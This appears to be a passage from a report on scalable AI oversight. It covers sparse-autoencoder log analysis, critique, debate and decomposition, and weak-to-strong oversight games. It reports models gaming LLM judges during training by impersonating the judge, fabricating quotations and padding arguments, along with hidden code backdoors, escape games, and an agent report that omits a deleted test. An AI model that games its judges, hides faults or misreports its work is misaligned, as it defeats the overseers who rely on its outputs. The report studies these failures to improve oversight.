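The researchers then gave a similar task to 32 people, who provided 277 answers on 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Eight hypotheses improved on that figure and ten made people less accurate:

| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the map into "mine" and "yours" | SAE | 100% | +52 |
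| More focus on opposing Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 |
| Imperial role-play | SAE | 83% | +35 |
| Formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% | −15 |
| Diplomacy in foreign languages | SAE | 20% | −28 |
| Less trouble with the tool for submitting orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 |

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses helped, compared with one of the six from summaries. The figures for individual hypotheses are very imprecise because about half of the answers were given without a hypothesis. That left around eight answers for each of the 18 hypotheses, so one person's choice could change a result by 12 points. The overall result is more informative. Experts had found most meta-features helpful, and language models had benefited from 90% of them, but people benefited from little more than half of those they tried.

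The hypothesis about foreign languages had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points, but when people used it, several of the pairs they were given contained no foreign language. The researchers had chosen excerpts where the features were active, so some features in this group had apparently responded to something other than their description. The task was also hard because people had little time and saw only short excerpts. A developer with whole games to read might do better.

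#### Using the features as advice

In the last test, Yan and colleagues took ten hypotheses about what became more common during successful training and put them in the untrained model's instructions. The model then averaged 43.65, a 14.2% gain over its average of 38.20 with the standard instructions.

The paper says that ten games had each set of instructions and reports a *t*-statistic of 2.91, with a *p*-value of 0.006. The statistic is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error. With standard deviations of 8.06 and 2.24 and *n* games on each side, it is

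*t* = 5.45 / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / *n*)

For ten games on each side, this gives 2.06 and a *p*-value just above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. For 20 games on each side, it gives 2.91. The improvement is therefore significant if the researchers played 40 games in total, but narrowly misses significance if they played 20.

The instructions also contained three example messages or diary entries for each behaviour, so the untrained model could have learned from the examples rather than the hypotheses. Two of the ten behaviours, opposing Germany and taking calculated risks, closely resemble hypotheses from the summaries. A comparison with the examples alone would have shown how much the SAE's descriptions added.

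### Wrong names, short windows and missing features

SAE counts have one clear advantage over a judge's report. Each activation belongs to a particular token, so the counts cannot include a message that is not in the text. However, the descriptions of the features can still be hallucinated, and an inaccurate description makes the count less informative.

*Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* includes an example of a misnamed feature. The researchers compared ordinary answers with versions laid out as questions and answers. One of the three features that differed most was named "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms" (Qt is a toolkit for programmers), presumably because it responded to the "Q" before each question. Someone who read only the feature names might conclude that the new versions discussed software, a mistake they would notice if they read the texts.

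A feature may also fail to activate on text that fits its name. If an SAE has one feature for dogs and another for poodles, the dog feature may not activate on text about poodles because the poodle feature activates instead. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it makes counts for the general feature too low. A larger reader model does not reliably solve such problems. Jiang and colleagues found that names matched activations better with Llama 70B than with the 8B version on chatbot answers, which resemble the SAE's training data. On biology abstracts and a mixed collection of texts, the larger model was no better. Agent logs, which are full of commands and error messages, may resemble chatbot conversations even less.

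Short windows are a more serious limit for agents. The service that Jiang and colleagues used accepted at most 2,048 tokens, and the Diplomacy study used windows half that long. If a player promises peace and attacks 5,000 tokens later, no window contains both events. Pooling records that both occurred somewhere in the game, but not whether the attack broke the promise. A player who attacked one country and kept a promise to another would have the same record. In the postage example, the features might show a deleted test and a cheerful closing report, but not that the report left out the deletion.

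The list of features is also fixed once training ends. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the planted-text test with a smaller model and an SAE of about 16,000 features, the SAE found none of the combinations. It had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its name.

The gaps in the larger SAE are more worrying for oversight because some are deliberate. Before release, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Goodfire says it removed about 3.5% of features for the 70B model, or 2,300, and about 30% for the 8B model. These figures include "dead" features that never activate, so it is unknown how many harmful features were removed. Jiang and colleagues found names for only 61,521 of the larger SAE's 65,536 features, and the removals can explain at most about 60% of the roughly 4,000 missing names.

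A company has a good reason to remove features that people could use to steer a model towards crime, but a developer searching logs for crime needs them. In the mixed collection, the SAE scored 0.06 at finding sexually explicit text and 0.18 at finding hostile language, while the embedding search that used an LLM scored 0.44 and 0.46. The removals may have contributed to the SAE's low scores, but nobody tested the cause, and the SAE still had a feature for erotic stories. The removals were also incomplete if the feature names are accurate, since the public catalogue Neuronpedia lists a feature in the released SAE that a language model named "provide harmful output".

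Goodfire offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request, but by February 2026 it had retired its own service for using the SAE.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Other researchers had already found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting known problems. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not in the training data. Linear probes, the simplest kind of activation probe, did better than SAEs. Partly because of this result, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

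Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion across many datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Classifiers that used SAE features did worse on average than logistic regression on the activations. Adding SAE features to a set of other methods did not consistently improve performance either.

We should generally expect this, because an SAE calculates its features from the activations. The features cannot contain information that the activations lack, and they usually contain less, because the SAE rebuilds the activations imperfectly. With enough labelled examples of a fault, a probe on the reader model's activations can use information that is missing from the SAE features.

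But a probe needs those labelled examples, so someone must already know about the fault. Nobody could have trained a probe for "I hope it is correct" before noticing the phrase. The negative results on detection therefore don't show whether SAEs help with discovery. The paper by Jiang and colleagues can be read as a reply on this point. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda worked on both that paper and the critical Google DeepMind study. Google DeepMind also continued to supply SAEs, including the set that Yan and colleagues used, which it released in December 2025.

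Some of the criticism does apply to discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to look for misleading correlations and poor-quality data. The results seemed promising, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern: apparent gains disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

Neither of the later studies fully rules out the same pattern. When looking for correlations, Jiang and colleagues compared their SAE with a topic model, an older method that works from the words in each document, and the SAE found stronger correlations. But for differences between collections, neither study tested the obvious alternative, which is to compare how often each word appears. This would need no reader model and would probably have found "Napoleon" and "emperor" in the late Diplomacy games. It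 would have had more trouble with habits such as correcting itself or issuing ultimatums, which the model can express in many different words.

### How open the search is

The SAE's clearest advantage over LLM judges is that it can find things nobody has named beforehand. Nobody wrote its list of features, which is far longer than any rubric. But people and language models still narrow the search before a person sees the results. Yan and colleagues kept features that changed with training and that a language model rated as interesting. If that model had rated the feature for repeated diary entries as uninteresting, the filter would have discarded it, just as an open-ended judge can dismiss a suspicious command as routine.

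Comparing frequencies also favours common behaviour. Suppose a feature is active in only one of the 900 games, and that game is in the last batch. The feature's correlation with the stage of training would be about 0.06. Random variation could give thousands of the 262,000 features a higher score, so this feature would never reach the top of the list. A developer could find the game by sorting all the games by that feature, but would first have to decide that the feature was worth checking.

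## Scalable oversight by critique, debate and decomposition

People may be unable to oversee AI output because there is too much of it, or because they can't tell whether it is right. Almost anyone could judge a single customer-service chat, but nobody could read ten million of them. Most people couldn't tell whether a new three-page mathematical proof was correct, even after long study. Judges, summaries and sparse autoencoders mainly address the problem of volume. Most research on scalable oversight addresses the problem of difficulty, in which a person or a weaker model has to supervise a more capable system. This oversight is meant to scale with the system's ability, which doesn't necessarily help with the volume of its output.

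### Three ways to review one code change

A long code change can be hard to judge and slow to read. Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of an online shop's payment software. The change covers 4,000 lines in 60 files, or about 50,000 tokens, and passes all the tests. In one file, the agent makes the refund function retry if the bank doesn't reply within five seconds. In another, it removes a reference number from each request because nothing in the shop's own software used it. But the bank used that number to recognise repeated requests, so the customer now gets two refunds when the bank is slow to reply.

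In critique, a second model reads the change and points out flaws for a person or a weaker judge to check. A good critic would cite the two edits and explain how they combine. The judge could check this by reading perhaps 40 lines, or by running a test in which the bank replies slowly. Critique should mainly reduce the number of faults the judge misses. It assumes that the critic can find the fault and that checking a complaint is easier than finding the fault unaided. It needs one extra request to a model.

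In debate, two models argue before a judge, one that the change is safe and the other that it isn't. If the first claims that banks ignore repeated refunds, the second can quote the bank's documentation, and the judge has to read only that passage. Debate should reduce both missed and invented evidence, because each side has a reason to expose the other's false claims. This assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, at least before this judge. Three rounds of two speeches each require six extra model calls.

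*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses mathematically how much oversight a debate requires, measured as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. It finds that this number can be very small even for complex questions. This is encouraging, but the result applies to exactly defined functions and doesn't estimate how many lines of code a real reviewer would have to read.

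Decomposition splits the task into parts small enough to check. Sixty calls could review one file each, and a judge could then combine the sixty reports. This should reduce the errors that long inputs cause. Decomposition assumes that correct answers about the parts combine into a correct answer about the whole, which is doubtful here because each edit looks reasonable in its own file.

The next table gives the cost of each method if Claude Opus 4.5 makes every call and writes 500 tokens each time, with no private reasoning and no discount for text it rereads:

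| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 50,000 | $0.26 |
| One critique, then a judge | 2 | 101,000 | $0.53 |
| Three rounds of debate, then a judge | 7 | 359,000 | $1.88 |
| Sixty reviews of single files, then a judge | 61 | 80,000 | $1.16 |

Decomposition makes the most calls but reads each line of code only once, and most of its cost comes from writing the sixty reports. Debate is expensive because every speaker rereads the whole change.

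### What critics miss and what they invent

CriticGPT was an early model trained to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then ranked critiques of it and noted whether each contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) recounts that evaluators preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. It adds that the model also invented bugs, but that a person working with the model invented fewer than the model alone.

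Much stronger models still miss many faults in code that has passed its tests. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels found that 55 were wrong. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering:

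| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Average cost per review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The reviewers rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, about 9%. When they rejected wrong changes, they usually named the fault that the stricter test had found. Missed faults were therefore a much bigger problem in this study than invented ones, which a person can remove by checking the complaints.

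The miss rates may be overestimates, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Without those cases, the benefit of high effort is no longer statistically supported for any of the models. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review.

A critic can also raise a plausible complaint and miss the real fault. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on small functions with one planted bug each. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. All five reviews of it questioned an assumption about sorting, missed the bug and declared the code correct. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100% across functions.

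Some complaints also take a lot of work to verify. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of research papers and were often impressed that the models had read the papers' code. One scientist thought a complaint about a missing check was correct, but hadn't read all the code, so couldn't rule out that the check was elsewhere. To confirm that something is absent, a person may have to read everything the critic read. Developers can avoid some of this work by requiring the critic to supply an input on which the program fails, since anyone can run the program on that input.

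### When debate helps a judge

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer. In experiments published in 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. The advantage was smaller when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, so some of the benefit probably came from giving the judge evidence that was otherwise hidden. In many of these studies, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easier to beat.

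*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison between open consultancy and debate. In open consultancy, a model solved a problem and argued for its own answer. In debate, a critic also read the answer and was free to agree or disagree. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and the answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

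The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had actually checked the answer themselves:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
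| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's complaints as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had written. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. But a developer could cheaply test whether a pair meets both conditions before paying for debates.

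Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the opening statements. For the payment software, this suggests a developer could pay $0.53 for one critique and a verdict instead of $1.88 for a full debate.

Studies that report larger gains from debate often use far more model calls. *VeRA* (2026) compared debate with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 answers to 58 problems. On average, debate reduced the number of wrong answers accepted from 24.7 to 3 and raised precision from 55.1% to 92.5%. But debate used up to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge used only one. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared methods with the same budget and found that small models did at least as well when they answered separately and voted as when they exchanged answers. Those models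 did not argue before a judge, so the result may not apply to every kind of debate.

#### Human judges and persuasive falsehoods

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

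The improvement is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 90 people read debates and about 80 used a consultant. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. Groups of people who decided by weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for models were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not quite significant.

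*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that there was no known published test in which any scalable oversight method had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't settle this, because they told each consultant which side to defend.

Critics of debate object that a persuasive model can win with a false claim. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined human judges' explanations of their decisions and found, in a small sample, that judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or other concrete evidence. This suggests requiring debaters to support claims with something the judge can inspect, such as a line of code or a test result. Such a rule would help less with questions about an agent's intent, because the agent's log may contain no passage that settles them.

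### Training models through debate

Persuasive falsehoods are a greater danger when developers use an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, because the model can learn which false arguments the judge accepts. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent reward hacking. They trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the model earned a reward of 0.75 if the judge accepted the answer in six votes. In debate training, the same model also played the critic, which earned the remaining 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only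 to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy eventually fell even as its reward rose. Debate with a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy stayed close to that peak. Training with an exact answer checker reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

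The critics also exploited the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited them to between 50 and 150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics made up quotations from the answer, and the judge often accepted them. Adding a rebuttal improved the weakened judge's verdicts, which supports the idea that an opponent can expose false claims. But the rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations, and Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

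### Faults that disappear when a task is split

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) was an early test of decomposition, applied to summarising whole books. It divided each book into passages, trained a model to summarise those first, and then had it summarise the summaries. A person could judge a higher-level summary by reading the ones below it instead of the book. This saves a lot of human time, but the person can't notice anything the lower summaries left out.

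The final judge could miss the double refund in the same way. If the reviewer of one file mentions the new retry and the reviewer of the other mentions the missing reference number, the judge may connect them. But if the second reviewer reports only that the agent tidied up the requests, no judge could find the fault from the reports alone. Asking each reviewer to list every change in behaviour would help, though it would make the reports longer.

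Developers can also split the review by question instead of by file. A reviewer who asks what happens when the bank is slow will follow the refund through both files. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) checks the work of research agents this way. One model writes a short synopsis of the trajectory, compares it with a list of known types of failure, and writes follow-up questions about the doubtful claims. A second model investigates those questions, and a judge decides. A question can cover more than one part of the work, but the questions depend on the list of known failures, so the method can miss new kinds of fault, much as a rubric does.

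Each additional part also adds a chance of error. If each of the sixty file reviews has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 70%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) argues that small steps make up for this because software can find and correct errors at every step. Taking the majority of three reviews of each file would reduce the chance to about 7%, but would take 120 more calls. Voting cannot catch the double refund if the fault isn't visible in either file alone.

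Some parts of a decomposed task may remain hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, which experts may disagree about. It argues that decomposition is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. They had language models of different abilities play four games, in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

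1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

A model's rating in one of these games can differ from its general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, then levels off. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis. If it is steeper for Guards, oversight gets easier as both become more capable.

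The model also allows oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, and both roles improve at the same rate. In a single step, the target's greater ability cancels the Guard's advantage, so the chance of success is 50%. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four steps of 100 points, the overall chance falls to 52%, because all four have to succeed.

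Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
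| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the judge has learned almost nothing. The estimate for Backdoor Code is closest to the payment software example, but it probably depends on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

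The games are simplified, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of testing models that had learned to. The percentages are therefore rough, but they show that a method can work well when the gap in ability is small and fail when it is large.

### Using these methods on large volumes

Critique and debate make each case more expensive to judge, so they suit cases that cheaper layers of review have already selected. Debating a million trajectories the length of the payment change would cost about $1.9 million, compared with $260,000 for one verdict on each. Debating only 5,000 suspicious ones would cost $9,400, and critiquing each of them once would cost about $2,700.

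These methods can also save human time on each selected case. A person can read the speeches in a three-round debate, about 2,250 words, in nine minutes, while reading the whole trajectory would take 2.6 hours. Checking the evidence would take additional time. Even without those checks, spending nine minutes on each of the 20 million trajectories in a trillion tokens would take one person more than 1,500 working years.

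A developer could instead label a limited number of cases with the expensive method and train a cheaper judge on them. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested a version of this on four narrow rules, such as never revealing employees' locations. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,000 artificial borderline examples for each rule. One copy of the model defended each proposed label to two other copies acting as judges. If either judge disagreed with the label, the system revised the example and tried again, and eventually discarded it if the disagreement remained.

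The researchers then trained smaller models on the surviving examples. The table shows accuracy on the test cases that people had written or labelled:

| Rule | GPT-4.1-nano before training | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1-nano after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond correctly to repeated messages | 52% | 94% | 96% |
| Keep employees' locations private | 70% | 87% | 87% |
| Follow instructions when planning research | 52% | 92% | 93% |
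| Recognise health advice | 80% | 73% | 89% |

The small model matched or beat the model that produced its training data. Each example takes about seven calls if it needs no revision, so generating a training set takes roughly as many calls as debating 1,000 real cases. A developer with millions of cases would very quickly save more calls than that.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from debate. In one test, a model trained on the checked examples was 85% accurate, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked examples and 53% for one trained on examples that a single model had written, criticised and revised. But the debate system also rejected and rewrote doubtful examples, and Mazza and Levi didn't test filtering the examples by a simple vote. Both researchers work for the company Plurai, and each human-checked test set had only 112 to 200 items.

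Other evidence suggests that judges can learn well when their labels are correct. Kenton and colleagues trained their critic on known answers, and it learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the weaker judge of the truth. If a critic detects a fault but can't convince the judge, a cheaper model trained on the judge's verdicts will learn the wrong label.

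*JudgePanel* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate a panel's discussion before giving its verdict. The model outperformed specialised judges with up to 70 billion parameters on four benchmarks, but it generated more text per verdict than an ordinary reasoning judge, which reduces the compute saved by using a smaller model.

A cheap judge can also make the same mistakes as expensive ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a cheaper judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer. A developer who checked the cheap judge only against those models would have missed nearly all of these errors.

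None of these studies trained a low-compute judge on verdicts from debates about long agent runs and then measured how many rare, serious faults it found. Training data for such a judge would be hard to get. Randomly chosen runs would contain hardly any serious faults. Debating flagged runs would produce more examples, but only of the kinds that the first layer already detects. A developer could have a model write artificial examples, as Mazza and Levi did, but their method started from a written rule.
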